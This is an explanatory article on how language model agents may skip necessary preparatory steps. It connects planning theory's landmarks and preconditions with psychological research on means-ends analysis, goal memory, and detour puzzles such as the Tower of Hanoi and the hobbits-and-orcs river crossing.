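# Skipped enabling subgoals in language model agents, and what research on human problem solving predicts

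## What an enabling subgoal is and what counts as skipping one

Many long tasks include a necessary step that isn't stated in the goal and brings no visible progress. A traveller may need a visa before the flight, and a programmer may need a working test server before any code is useful. People sometimes leave such steps out, and psychologists have studied when and why. Language model agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by acting on computers, may fail for the same reason. Knowing whether they do would help forecast how long a task agents will be able to complete. Finding out requires careful definitions, because a failed run can look much the same from outside whether the agent never thought of the step or tried it and got it wrong.

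A language model is a program, trained on a large amount of text, that takes in text and produces more of it. To turn one into an agent, developers run it in a loop. The model reads the instruction and writes an action, such as a shell command or a click on a web page. The surrounding software carries out the action and adds the result to what the model reads next, and the model chooses again. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage*, describe the loop as observation, planning, action and a memory update. The agent never has direct access to the true state of the world. Liu, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Verify-Backtrack Loop*, formalize this by making each choice depend on a history, which consists of the instruction and then every action with the observation that followed it. To judge whether a database is running on a server, for example, the agent has only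 the relevant lines of its history, and there may be none.

### Preconditions, effects and landmarks

The exact vocabulary comes from automated planning, a branch of computer science, much older than language models, in which a program searches for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. Hoffmann, Porteous and Sebastia (2011), in *Ordered Landmarks in Planning*, set it out as follows. A state $s$ is a set of facts, the ones that are true at that moment. An action $a$ has preconditions $pre(a)$, the facts that must hold before anyone can carry it out. Its effects are a list $add(a)$ of facts that it makes true and a list $del(a)$ of facts that it makes false. Carrying out $a$ in $s$ gives

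$$Result(s, a) = (s \cup add(a)) \setminus del(a) \quad \text{if } pre(a) \subseteq s,$$

and if some precondition is missing, there is no result at all. A task consists of the available actions, an initial state $I$ and a set $G$ of goal facts. A plan is any sequence of actions that leads from $I$ to a state containing all of $G$.

A landmark is a fact that is true at some point in every valid plan. Formally, $L$ is a landmark if, for every plan $\langle a_1, \dots, a_n \rangle$, $L$ belongs to the state that the first $i$ actions produce, for some $i$ from 0 to $n$. Facts that hold at the start are trivially landmarks (take $i = 0$), and so are the goal facts (take $i = n$). If a task has no solution, every fact is a landmark, because there is no plan to serve as a counterexample.

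An enabling subgoal is narrower than a landmark. It is a state worth reaching only because it satisfies the precondition of a later, necessary action. This excludes the initial facts, the goal itself, and side effects. For example, if starting a database always creates a log file, and every plan starts the database, then "log file exists" is a landmark, but it is not a precondition of any later action. Such cases are a minority. Hoffmann and colleagues remark that a fact is typically a landmark because it is a shared precondition for reaching some other landmark.

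"Enabling subgoal" is a working term, though Liu and colleagues use it in this sense in passing. Other fields have different terms for the same or a similar idea. Planning researchers use "precondition" for what a single action requires and "landmark" for what no plan can avoid. *Goal Recognition over Imperfect Domain Models* (2020) defines an action landmark as an action that every plan must contain. In *ACPBench*, a set of planning questions for language models, Kokel, Katz and colleagues (2025) write of the "prerequisites" that a model must identify when a user asks it to execute a particular function. In research on means-ends analysis, a theory of how solvers generate subgoals, the usual term is "operator subgoal", which means the subgoal of making an action, or operator, possible.

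### A bug fix that must go out

Suppose a developer asks an agent to release a fix for a bug. At the start, the code contains the bug, the test database is off, the tests do not pass and no fix is live. The goal is the single fact "fix live", and the agent has four actions.

| Action | What it needs | What it makes true |
|---|---|---|
| Edit the code | nothing | code edited |
| Start the test database | nothing | database running |
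| Run the tests | code edited, database running | tests passing |
| Release | tests passing | fix live |

The goal does not mention a database, but working backwards shows that "database running" is still a landmark. Only the release makes the fix live, and the release needs passing tests. Only a test run makes the tests pass, and the test run needs the database. Every plan therefore goes through a state in which the database is running. Removing the action that starts the database confirms this, because the goal can then no longer be reached. The same argument shows that "code edited" is a landmark, but it does not determine which of the two comes first, so there are exactly two four-step plans.

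With only four actions, anyone can work out by hand whether a fact is a landmark. But Hoffmann and colleagues proved that the general problem is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, and no fast method is known. Researchers can therefore be certain that an agent left out a landmark only when the task's structure is known because someone built or mapped it. On a messy real task, they have to rely on someone's interpretation of the log.

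Starting the database also looks like no progress, because none of the goal facts is true before or after it. Strictly, the same holds for editing the code, but the edit changes what users will receive, so an onlooker would call that getting closer. The database isn't part of the product, and the developer could switch it off as soon as the tests pass without changing the released fix. The planning program LAMA, described in *The LAMA Planner* (Richter and Westphal, 2014), would count the step as progress, because it estimates the distance to the goal by counting the landmarks still to be reached. That count is four at the beginning and three once the database is running. However, only a solver that has already worked out the landmarks can use this measure.

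### Six failures that look alike

Now suppose the agent fails. The run ends with no fix live, and the problem involves the database. In the strict sense, an agent skips a necessary enabling subgoal if it never pursues it, meaning that it takes no action aimed at it. Under this definition, the possible histories are classified as follows.

| What the agent did | Skipping? |
|---|---|
| Never considered the database | Yes |
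| Considered it and judged it unneeded | Yes |
| Wrongly believed that it was running | Borderline |
| Tried to start it and failed | No |
| Started it and lost track of it | No |
| Ran the tests before starting it | No, unless it never went on to start it |

An agent that never considers the database and one that judges it unneeded produce the same list of actions, for different reasons. Only the reasoning that the model writes between actions distinguishes them. The first agent fails to generate the subgoal, so its reasoning never mentions the database. The second generates the subgoal but rejects it because of a false belief about what the tests require, and its reasoning includes a statement that they can run without the database.

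An agent that wrongly believes the database is running also has a false belief, but about the present state. It takes no action aimed at the database, so this strictly meets the definition of a skip. It seems better to treat the case separately, though, because the agent knew the requirement and one status check would have corrected its belief. Wang and colleagues have a separate label for such errors, "false assumption", and give the example of an agent that assumes certain files belong to the user without checking who owns them. They also describe a mixed case, in which a shell command fails for lack of permission, but the agent misses the error message and continues as if the command had worked. An agent that did this when starting the database would have a false belief, but it would not have skipped the subgoal, because it made an attempt.

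Losing track is a failure of memory. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks on ordinary computer desktops, agents forgot information they had gathered early when it was kept only in a compressed form of their reasoning. In the bug-fix example, an agent might start the database at one address and, two hundred steps later, point the tests at another. In a related case, the agent writes "start the database" into its plan but never does it. This case is more troublesome because the agent's list of actions looks exactly like a skip.

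In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, James Reason distinguishes four stages at which an omission can arise. A person can overlook the need for an action while planning, forget the intention, leave the action out during execution, or fail to notice in a later check that it is missing. Reason expects omissions to be the most common type of human error because they can arise at so many stages. Strict skipping occurs during planning. If an agent planned a step and then forgot it, the omission is a memory failure, even though no action ever aimed at the step. To recognise this kind of omission, an investigator has to read the plan as well as the actions.

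Running the tests too early does little harm here. The tests fail because they can't connect to the database, so the agent starts it and runs them again. (If the agent never starts the database, the early test run was only a symptom, and one of the other rows gives the reason.) In other tasks, doing steps in the wrong order is fatal. *PrefixGuard* (2026), a study of ways to warn of agents' failures during a run, describes a retail task in which an agent running on GPT-4.1 requested both a return and an exchange on the same order. An exchange requires the order's status to be "delivered", which it was at first. But the agent requested the return first, which changed the status, and the system then rejected the exchange. Another model, o4-mini, made the exchange first and completed the task. The failed run wasn't missing a step, but the agent's own return request removed the precondition for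 the exchange.

Existing schemes for labelling failures do not follow these distinctions. *TIMID* (2026), which detects mistakes in videos of robots, separates badly done actions from violations of procedure, and counts both skipped prerequisites and wrong order as violations of procedure. Wang and colleagues include omitted prerequisites under "planning error", along with bad ordering and inefficiency, and one run can have several of their labels. *Leveraging Trajectory Graphs for Pre-Execution Error Diagnosis in Agentic LLM Systems* (2026) labels actions that come too soon "Precondition Not Met", though a premature action could come from any row of the table above. It has a separate label for the opposite fault, in which a travel-planning agent has all the information it needs but does not write the final plan.

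The closest label to strict skipping is "missing step" in *Embodied Agent Interface* (2024), a benchmark of simulated household tasks. It applies when an action's precondition is not met, as when a robot tries to take an object out of a box it has not opened. Steps in the wrong order have a separate label. The models in that test wrote out the whole sequence of actions in advance, so they could not try a step, fail and try again. This makes the label easier to interpret, but also a poor guide to agents that see the result of each action before choosing the next.

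### Where the definition strains

An agent may discover some prerequisites only when an action fails. In Liu and colleagues' formal description, the subgoals and their order exist in the task, but the agent isn't told what they are. One of their test tasks asks the agent to settle the costs of a dinner through a simulated payment app, by requesting taxi money from the user's roommates and paying Nancy for the food. The agent's first request for Nancy's contact details returned error 401, the web's code for missing credentials. Being logged in was a landmark from the start, because the definition refers to plans and not to what anyone knows. But an agent that learns of the requirement from the error and then logs in has not skipped the subgoal, because "never pursuing" applies to the whole run.

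In the run that Liu and colleagues present as the failure in this task, a small model in the ordinary loop passed one of ten checks. The same model passed all ten when an added mechanism put the missing login on an explicit stack of goals. The failed run does not count as skipping a prerequisite, because the agent tried to log in several times, with the arguments in the wrong format.

In some tasks the warning comes too late or not at all, for instance if the first failed release locks everybody out. Under a strict reading of the definition, an agent can skip a step in these tasks that no solver could have foreseen. Such a skip reveals nothing about the agent, so a fair count would exclude these tasks.

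A step can also be useful without being necessary. Reading the error log before editing the code will usually save time, but some plans reach the goal without it, so an agent that does not read the log has not skipped an enabling subgoal. Richter and Westphal make a similar distinction for the order of steps. In their example, a truck has to bring a box to an airport. Loading the box before driving there is "reasonable" but not necessary, because the driver could go to the airport, come back for the box and go again.

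A limit on the number of steps can make a useful step necessary. Liu and colleagues allowed 40 actions on the ordinary tasks of AppWorld, the set of simulated apps that includes the dinner bill. A landmark has to be true in every plan that fits the limit, so ruling out longer plans can add landmarks but not remove them. If finding the bug without the error log takes fifty steps, then "log read" is a landmark of the forty-step version of the task. Whether an agent counts as having skipped a necessary step can therefore depend on the limit the experimenter set.

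Finally, a task may have two routes with no intermediate step in common. If the developer asks only that users stop running into the bug, the agent can edit, test and release as before, or it can get a manager's approval and restore the previous version of the product. No intermediate fact is true in every plan, so the only landmarks left are those in the initial state and the goal. Planning theory partly remedies this with the disjunctive landmark, a set of facts of which at least one must come true in every plan. Richter and Westphal give the example of a box that can travel in either of two planes. The box must be in one of them at some point, but it doesn't matter which. In the bug example, "database running or approval given" is such a set, and an agent that pursues neither has skipped an enabling subgoal in the strict sense.

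An agent that sets out to fix the code without considering the database has still left out a prerequisite of its own plan, though not of the task. A test from Kokel and colleagues fits this looser sense of prerequisite. It removes an action from a particular plan and checks whether the remaining actions still form a valid plan. By this test, starting the database is necessary if the agent plans to fix the code, but unnecessary if it plans to ask the manager.

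## Means-ends analysis: how an unmet condition becomes a subgoal

In the bug-fix example, working backwards from the release showed that the test database had to be started, a step that was not in the stated goal. In the late 1950s Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote a program that reasons this way, the General Problem Solver (GPS). They intended it as both a theory of human thinking and a work of artificial intelligence. Its method, means-ends analysis, explains how a solver can find an enabling subgoal that nobody has pointed out, and also implies that the solver will miss some.

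### From a difference to a subgoal

GPS starts with a present state, a desired state and a set of actions. Its three kinds of goal are transform, reduce and apply.

To *transform* the present state into the desired one, GPS compares the two. If they match, it has finished; otherwise, it picks the most important difference and sets the goal of reducing it.

To *reduce* a difference, GPS uses a table that links each type of difference to the actions that can change it. It picks one of those actions and sets the goal of applying it.

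To *apply* an action, GPS compares the action's preconditions with the current state. If they all hold, it carries out the action and compares the new state with the desired one. If one doesn't hold, GPS treats the mismatch as another difference and sets the goal of reducing it.

Enabling subgoals arise when the action in an apply goal has an unmet precondition. Under the rule in Simon's own 1963 summary, reprinted in *Executable Archaeology of Programs That Model Programming* (Shrager, Pitman and Golec, 2026), the program works out what kind of object the action would apply to, then tries to turn the present object into one of that kind.

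*Problem Solving and Learning* (Anderson, 1993) quotes Newell and Simon's illustration of the method. A parent wants to take a child to nursery school, but the car's battery is dead.

| Difference | Action that reduces it | Unmet precondition |
|---|---|---|
| The child is not at the school | Drive there | The car works |
| The car does not work | Have a repair shop fit a new battery | The shop knows about the problem |
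| The shop does not know | Telephone the shop | None |

Each unmet precondition becomes the difference in the next row. The parent then acts in the reverse order, first telephoning, then getting the battery, then driving. Telephoning doesn't bring the child any closer to the school, so comparing "child at home" with "child at school" wouldn't suggest it. The parent thinks of calling only by asking what each action needs.

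Simon also tried the method on programming with his Heuristic Compiler of 1961, which wrote short routines in an early computer language. Shrager and colleagues later got it running again from a printout. One of its tasks, replacing the symbol at the top of a storage cell, is about the smallest possible case of a program discovering an enabling subgoal. The table of differences led to an action called REPLACE, which takes the new symbol from a second cell, but that cell did not yet hold the symbol. The program therefore made getting the symbol there a subproblem, found that an action called LOAD would do so, and produced a correct routine that loads and then replaces.

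### The Tower of Hanoi as a stack of goals

Longer chains of subgoals are easier to follow in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle psychologists have used for decades. Three disks of different sizes are stacked on the leftmost of three pegs, with the largest, disk 3, at the bottom. The solver has to rebuild the stack on the rightmost peg, moving one disk at a time and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one.

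A means-ends solver looks for the most important difference between the current state and the goal. Here disk 3 is on the wrong peg, so the solver sets the goal of moving it. Disk 2 is on top of disk 3, so the solver sets the goal of moving disk 2 to the middle. Disk 1 blocks disk 2, so it sets the goal of moving disk 1 to the right. Nothing blocks disk 1, so the solver can make the first move. It has set three goals before moving a disk, and two of them have to wait.

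| Move | Goals still waiting, oldest first | New goals set before the move |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Disk 1 to the right | Disk 3 to the right, disk 2 to the middle | 3 |
| 2. Disk 2 to the middle | Disk 3 to the right | 0 |
| 3. Disk 1 to the middle | Disk 3 to the right | 1 |
| 4. Disk 3 to the right | None | 0 |
| 5. Disk 1 to the left | Disk 2 to the right | 2 |
| 6. Disk 2 to the right | None | 0 |
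| 7. Disk 1 to the right | None | 1 |

Computer scientists call this arrangement a stack, because the solver always works on the newest goal and returns to an older one when the newest is done. The solver has to keep the goal of moving disk 3 while it makes the three moves that clear the way for it. With $n$ disks, the solver starts by stacking $n$ goals and has to keep the goal for the largest disk through $2^{n-1} - 1$ moves, which is seven moves with four disks and fifteen with five.

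People talk this way when they solve the puzzle aloud. Anderson quotes a solver who starts by saying that disk 4 has to go to the third peg. Disk 3 is in the way, so it has to go to the second peg, but disk 1 is in the way there, so the solver moves disk 1. Anderson and a colleague also found that the time people take to make a move is strongly correlated with the number of subgoals they must set before it. In the three-disk puzzle, the longest pauses should therefore come before moves 1 and 5.

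### Where subgoals get lost

A computer running GPS can keep a stack of any depth that fits in its memory, but people can't. In his 1975 analysis of the Tower of Hanoi, Simon distinguished several strategies that all solve the puzzle in the fewest moves but differ in what the solver must remember. The strategy in the table, which he called goal recursion, puts a heavy load on memory. With a perceptual strategy, the solver doesn't have to remember the goals, because after each move they can work them out again by looking at the pegs to find the largest disk that is out of place and whatever blocks it.

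A solver who knows the pattern needs no subgoals. On odd-numbered moves, the solver shifts the smallest disk one peg further round, always in the same direction, and on even-numbered moves, makes the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk. The seven moves in the table fit this rule, so someone who sees only the moves can't tell whether the solver reasoned backwards from preconditions or followed the rule.

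When people do rely on remembered goals, remembering them takes time. In 2001 Anderson and Scott Douglass analysed how long people took over each move in fifteen-move problems, the length of the four-disk puzzle. Forming and storing goals both affected the times, but retrieving a goal set aside earlier mattered most. *Interruption of the tower of London task* reports that, in a similar puzzle, people took time to recover the goal they had been pursuing after an unexpected interruption. They took longer if the goal had been suspended for longer or the interruption was more complex.

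Altmann and Trafton (2002) concluded in *Memory for goals* that people have no special stack for goals. In their view, early researchers assumed a perfectly reliable stack to keep their simulations simple, and later psychologists mistook the assumption for a finding. They point out that when a task doesn't force people to take up the newest goal first, people choose goals in quite idiosyncratic orders.

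Altmann and Trafton's alternative treats a goal like any other memory. The most active goal directs behaviour. Old goals fade slowly and compete with it, so a person has to spend time strengthening a new goal before acting on it. But the more strongly a goal is encoded, the more it interferes once it is out of date. To recover a suspended goal, the person needs a cue that is present both when the goal is set aside and when it is time to resume it. Altmann and Trafton tested the model by simulating the times and errors of people solving the Tower of Hanoi, where the disks can serve as cues.

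Deep goal stacks should therefore cause trouble when a goal has to wait a long time and nothing in view serves as a reminder of it. The goal is then forgotten rather than skipped, so strict skips must have another cause.

A skipped subgoal most likely comes from a precondition that the solver has not represented. GPS finds an unmet precondition by comparing its description of an action with the present state. If the description leaves the precondition out, the comparison shows no difference and GPS sets no subgoal. A developer who doesn't know that the tests need a database will think the tests are ready to run as soon as the code is edited. Neither a good memory nor careful reasoning from the description would help the developer notice the gap. Anderson makes much the same point about children, citing David Klahr's argument that they are quite capable of means-ends analysis and often fail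 because they represent the problem inadequately.

Soar has the same weakness, although it creates subgoals more freely. Newell, John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom developed the program from the early 1980s as a general model of thinking. It creates a subgoal whenever it can't continue because it has no action to propose, can't decide between several, or can't carry out the one it has chosen. Its developers call all of these halts impasses, a broader use of the word than in research on insight. When Soar can't carry out a chosen action, it can look for other actions that would make that action possible, as GPS does.

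Suppose Soar has chosen to run the tests while the database is off. If its knowledge about running tests includes the need for the database, it stops and sets a subgoal of starting the database. Otherwise it issues the command and discovers the requirement only if it can interpret the resulting error. Soar doesn't forget its goals because, as Altmann and Trafton note, its goal stack is part of a working memory whose contents are always available. A precondition missing from a solver's knowledge is therefore a problem even if the solver has perfect memory.

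A solver can also lose a subgoal by achieving it and then undoing it. The standard example is the Sussman anomaly, which the computer scientist Gerald Sussman described in the 1970s. Block C stands on block A, and block B stands beside them on the table. The solver must get A onto B and B onto C, moving one block at a time.

Suppose the solver begins with "A on B". It has to clear A, so it moves C to the table and then puts A on B. To achieve "B on C", it must then take A off B, which undoes "A on B". Beginning with "B on C" is worse, because it leaves A under both of the other blocks. The shortest plan is to move C to the table, then B onto C, then A onto B. To find it, the solver has to interrupt its work on "A on B" after one move and achieve "B on C" first.

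The damage depends on whether the solver rechecks subgoals it has already achieved. GPS compares the whole state with the desired one after each change, so it would detect that A is no longer on B and put it back, taking five moves instead of three. A solver that doesn't recheck "A on B" would stop with A on the table. Strictly speaking, it hasn't skipped a subgoal, because it pursued them all. Its fault is closer to the one in the retail task, where the agent's own return request made the exchange impossible.

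The Heuristic Compiler shows that a solver can miss a precondition even when it has represented it. Shrager and colleagues found that the version on their printout did not at first write the routine that replaces a symbol. The program held two descriptions of the routine and always began with the one that Simon thought easier to work from. When that description led to no progress, the program stopped without trying the other, from which it would have derived the subgoal of loading the symbol. After Shrager and colleagues deleted the unhelpful description, the program produced the correct code, using actions and preconditions it already had.

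### Language models with every precondition in the prompt

A solver that uses means-ends analysis should therefore rarely skip a precondition that is written down, though this can happen, as in the Heuristic Compiler's case. It should often skip preconditions that are not written down.

How far to trust this depends partly on how much people actually use means-ends analysis. Anderson thought the method was probably innate in humans and other primates, and that it had explained more behaviour than any other, from puzzles to everyday life. But *The Problems with Problem Solving* (Ohlsson, 2012) concluded that Newell and Simon's search for general problem-solving strategies had failed. Ohlsson kept their broader idea that people solve unfamiliar problems by trying out actions mentally and backing up when the results look bad, but he called it seriously incomplete because it doesn't explain where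 people get their representation of a problem. That gap matters here because means-ends analysis predicts what a solver will do with a precondition it has represented, but not which preconditions it will represent.

Early results from language models did not look like means-ends analysis, in which a solver that cannot carry out an action works out what the action requires. Kokel and colleagues, introducing their planning questions, cite a 2024 study in which GPT-4 Turbo planned trips. They report that in more than 30% of the failed plans, the model kept repeating an invalid action even after being told that it was invalid.

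Newer models do far better. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) gave models 360 new planning tasks, 45 in each of eight domains, including stacking blocks and delivering packages. The prompt contained the full formal description of the domain, including every action's preconditions, and a reminder that each action must be applicable when the plan reaches it. Each model had one attempt and no tools, and a separate program checked the plans. The classical planners used for comparison, such as LAMA, had 30 minutes per task.

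Corrêa and colleagues then repeated the test after replacing every meaningful name, such as "drive" or "truck", with a random string. The preconditions and effects stayed the same.

| Solver | Tasks solved, ordinary names | Tasks solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (best classical planner) | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (classical planner) | 204 | 204 |
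| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |

The checking program rejects any plan that contains an action with an unmet precondition, so the model left out no necessary enabling subgoal in the tasks it solved. Some of the plans are very long, including a valid 1,729-step plan from GPT-5.

Spanner is the most relevant of the eight domains. A worker collects spanners while walking to a gate, then uses them to tighten nuts there. The path is one-way, so the worker can't go back for a missed spanner, and picking one up doesn't immediately tighten any nuts. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 of these tasks, while Scorpion Maidu solved 30 and LAMA 15. With random names, the two models still solved 38 and 44.

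In Rovers, where planetary vehicles collect samples, take pictures and send back data, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 16 of 45 tasks, about half as many as Scorpion Maidu. The scores don't show whether the model skipped preparatory steps, because they don't distinguish one kind of error from another. Rovers has more kinds of action and longer chains of preparation, but its tasks can also need more than a thousand actions, and a single error anywhere makes a plan invalid.

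Means-ends analysis in GPS depends on preconditions and effects, so replacing the names with random ones should make no difference, and it makes none to the classical planners. With random names, GPT-5 solved about a quarter fewer tasks and DeepSeek-R1 about two fifths fewer, which suggests that part of these models' success comes from knowing what trucks and packages are usually for. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 14 fewer tasks, but it wrote much longer reasoning.

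That reasoning also shows that Gemini 3.1 Pro regularly identified four of the eight disguised domains from their structure, including the block-stacking one, so memories of similar tasks may have helped. But it lost only seven tasks in total across the four domains it never identified, so recognition can't be the main explanation.

The same reasoning traces are a reason not to read too much into the scores. In the block-stacking tasks, Gemini models often put every block on the table first and then build the goal towers from the bottom up. A solver that does this never encounters the Sussman anomaly, because it places each block only after the one below it is in its final position. The strategy is sound, but it doesn't require the solver to work out what each action needs. As with the pattern for the Tower of Hanoi, a solver can find the same correct sequence of moves in several ways. Kokel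 and colleagues give this as a reason for testing the component skills separately, since reaching a goal doesn't show that an agent can plan.

### Two planning abilities

Such a test of component skills gives a less favourable result. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, used ACPBench Hard, a version of Kokel's questions in which models produce answers instead of choosing them. It has 130 questions of each of eight types. In one type, models have to say what an action would change, and in another they have to name a landmark.

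Huang and colleagues wanted to know whether the questions measure one planning ability or several. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each test-taker's ability $\theta$ and each question's difficulty $b$ from the pattern of right and wrong answers. The version that gave the best balance of fit and simplicity had two abilities, with the probability of a correct answer being

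$$p = \sigma(\theta_1 - b_1) \times \sigma(\theta_2 - b_2),$$

where $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Because the formula multiplies the two terms, strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in the other.

Huang and colleagues call the first ability operational reasoning, which covers judging what an action does and whether a given plan works. They call the second structural enumeration, which covers finding landmarks and judging what can ever become true. Model size had a large effect on operational reasoning (a coefficient of 4.34 on a logarithmic scale of size) and almost none on structural enumeration (0.07). Letting the models reason step by step improved operational reasoning but made structural enumeration slightly worse.

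The landmark questions are the most relevant to skipping. A solver that reasons backwards should be able to name a landmark in many tasks, because it can take an action that every plan needs and look at its preconditions. On average, the models named one in 24.5% of cases. With step-by-step reasoning, they were right 78.3% of the time when they answered yes or no to a proposed landmark, but only 29.3% of the time when they had to find one themselves. Recognising a necessary step is evidently much easier than thinking of it, though guessing would get some of the yes-or-no questions right.

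The reachability questions are less relevant. Answering them means finding a fact or an action that can never become possible, which in principle requires checking everything that could happen, and a means-ends solver doesn't need to do that. The models correctly named an impossible action only 2.9% of the time, but a person could do equally badly and still remember to charge the car battery. The division between the two abilities is also less clear than their names suggest. Listing every action that is possible in a given state sounds like a local task, but the models got it right only 15.5% of the time.

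Huang and colleagues tested whether the models' hidden states, the numbers inside the network as it processes a question, contain information about landmarks that is missing from the models' answers. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to tell from these numbers whether a proposed answer was valid. Over all question types, the probe was right 66% of the time, while the models' own judgements were right 50% of the time. The probe reached 88% on questions about the effects of an action, but only about 58% on questions about landmarks. The models may hold some unused information about landmarks, but the probe found little of it.

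In a further experiment, Huang and colleagues tried to supply what was missing by giving one model, Qwen3.5-27B, a complete and correct list of what could be reached. Its accuracy on questions about reachable facts rose from 56.9% to 70.0%, but its accuracy on landmark questions hardly changed, going from 53.8% to 52.3%. A general-purpose memory of written reflections, with no such list in it, raised the landmark score to 65.4%. Huang and colleagues take the experiment as support for their account of the second ability. That seems right for reachability, but the landmark scores suggest some other difficulty.

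"Insensitive to scale" describes the flat line for an estimated ability, not the raw score on landmark questions. Larger models may well name more landmarks correctly, with the statistical analysis attributing the improvement to the first ability. The 53.8% comes from one of the largest models in the study and is well above the 29.3% average for step-by-step reasoning.

The larger reservation is that Huang and colleagues tested only open models with at most 27 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), whereas DeepSeek-R1, the weakest of the three leading models in the planning study, has 671 billion. They accept that different abilities may appear at larger scales. GPT-4.1 solved 20 tasks with ordinary names and GPT-5 solved 205, so a trend among small models is a poor guide to what large ones can do.

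For large models, the planning results deserve more weight, and they agree with the first half of the prediction. When the preconditions are in the prompt, the best models usually respect them, even in plans of hundreds of steps. It is much less clear that they do so by means-ends analysis. A direct test would ask a model to name the landmarks of tasks it had solved, and neither study did this. The planning tasks can't test the other half of the prediction, because their formal descriptions have to list every precondition of every action.

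## Necessary moves that lead away from the goal

A solver can know every rule of a task and still avoid a necessary step because it makes the situation look worse. For example, an engineer moving a website's database to a new server may first have to take a working site offline. An engineer who judges each action by how much closer it seems to bring the goal will put that step off, perhaps forever. Psychologists have studied such steps since the 1970s, using puzzles simple enough that every possible state can be mapped.

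### Choosing moves by nearness

Hill climbing means always choosing the move that seems to bring the state nearest to the goal. If $h(s)$ is the solver's estimate of how near state $s$ is, a hill climber picks

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \, h(Result(s, a))$$

from the actions it can carry out at that moment. The name compares the solver to a walker in fog who always steps uphill and may end up on a small hill with the mountain still ahead.

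Means-ends analysis also looks for actions that bring the state closer to the goal, so the two methods often choose the same move. They differ when the best action isn't available yet. Means-ends analysis then sets a subgoal of meeting the action's preconditions, the conditions it requires, whereas hill climbing takes the best available action and so needs no knowledge of preconditions.

In the bug-fix example, a hill climber that counts true goal facts gets no guidance at first and can find the right step only by luck. In a goal-subgoal conflict, that count is misleading, because a necessary step makes the state look less like the goal. The three-disk Tower of Hanoi has one such step, the third move. The first move puts the smallest disk on the right-hand peg, where it has to be at the end, and the third move takes it off. A solver that counts disks on the right-hand peg would not make the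 third move.

Whether a step is a detour depends on how the solver measures distance to the goal. If the solver could count the moves still needed, every correct move would reduce the count, and none would be a detour. People rarely know that count, so they judge distance by how closely a state resembles the goal. Anderson notes that people are very reluctant to move to states that resemble the goal less, and that other animals also have trouble with detours. Anderson considers this reluctance adaptive, since heading towards the goal works for most problems. On this view, part of learning to solve a kind of problem is finding a better measure of similarity.

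### Three hobbits, three orcs and a boat for two

The standard puzzle for studying detours has three hobbits and three orcs on one bank of a river. All six must cross in a boat that holds two and can't cross empty. If orcs outnumber hobbits on either bank, the orcs kill the hobbits there. (Older versions have missionaries and cannibals.) The shortest solution takes eleven crossings and is unique apart from small variations at the start and end.

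| Crossing | Who is in the boat | Far bank afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two orcs over | 2 orcs |
| 2 | One orc back | 1 orc |
| 3 | Two orcs over | 3 orcs |
| 4 | One orc back | 2 orcs |
| 5 | Two hobbits over | 2 hobbits, 2 orcs |
| 6 | One hobbit and one orc back | 1 hobbit, 1 orc |
| 7 | Two hobbits over | 3 hobbits, 1 orc |
| 8 | One orc back | 3 hobbits |
| 9 | Two orcs over | 3 hobbits, 2 orcs |
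| 10 | One orc back | 3 hobbits, 1 orc |
| 11 | Two orcs over | Everyone |

Someone has to row the boat back, so every second crossing reduces the number of travellers on the far bank. Only the sixth crossing takes two back. There are five ways to load the boat at that point. Sending back a single hobbit, a single orc or two orcs leaves hobbits outnumbered on one bank. Sending back two hobbits is legal but undoes the previous crossing, so the remaining option is to send back one hobbit and one orc.

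A solver who judges moves by the number of travellers on the far bank has no reason to prefer this move. Both legal moves reduce the count from four to two, while the illegal moves that send back a single traveller would leave three. Looking ahead one more crossing doesn't help, because both routes can bring the count back to four. The routes differ only after a third crossing, when the correct one leaves three travellers on the far bank and the other leaves two.

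People do get stuck here. John Thomas and James Greeno each published experiments on the puzzle in 1974. Thomas found that solvers made a run of moves at increasing speed, paused for a long time and then made another run, as if planning the journey in three or four blocks. In *A process model for Missionaries-Cannibals and other river-crossing problems*, Jeffries, Polson and colleagues (1977) gave people the puzzle with four different cover stories. The story didn't affect how many legal moves people needed, but it greatly affected how many illegal moves they tried. Anderson's textbook on cognitive psychology reports that about a third of these solvers went back to the previous state instead of making the sixth crossing.

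The difficulty also appeared in a later computer version of the puzzle. Knowles and Delaney (2005), in *Lasting Reductions in Illegal Moves Following an Increase in Their Cost*, analysed 64 students who solved it within 20 minutes. Students working under the ordinary rules visited two states more often, and made more illegal moves there, than the average for the other states. One of the two was the state before the sixth crossing.

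The other was the state before the third crossing, a forward move that takes two orcs over to join the one already there. Knowles and Delaney suggest that this move looks like a dead end. With three orcs waiting, any two hobbits who cross would be outnumbered. Only someone who thinks one crossing further will notice that an orc has to row the boat back. So a move can deter people even if it doesn't lead away from the goal.

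Knowles and Delaney also tested whether making students more cautious would help them find the way across. After each move that endangered the hobbits, some students had to rate ten words for pleasantness before they could continue. In a second experiment, with 81 students, those who faced this penalty averaged 2.4 illegal moves per solution, compared with 6.5 for the rest, but the number of legal moves did not differ significantly.

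### What the models of human solvers assumed

Means-ends analysis alone does not easily explain these results. Anderson points out that in some puzzles the actions have no chain of prerequisites to work back through, so even a means-ends solver will look like a hill climber. The three-stage model by Jeffries and colleagues combined means-ends heuristics with assumptions about memory and a check for illegal moves. It also assumed that the solver considers possible moves in a fixed order.

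*A production system model for human problem solving* (Schmalhofer and Polson, 1986) tested the last assumption on 120 students with a larger puzzle, in which five hobbits and five orcs share a boat that holds three. Two groups could see every possible move and the state it would lead to. A third group saw only the current state. All three groups averaged between 27 and 28 legal moves and took equally long to make them. Schmalhofer and Polson concluded that people neither go through a fixed list nor work out the result of a move before deciding on it.

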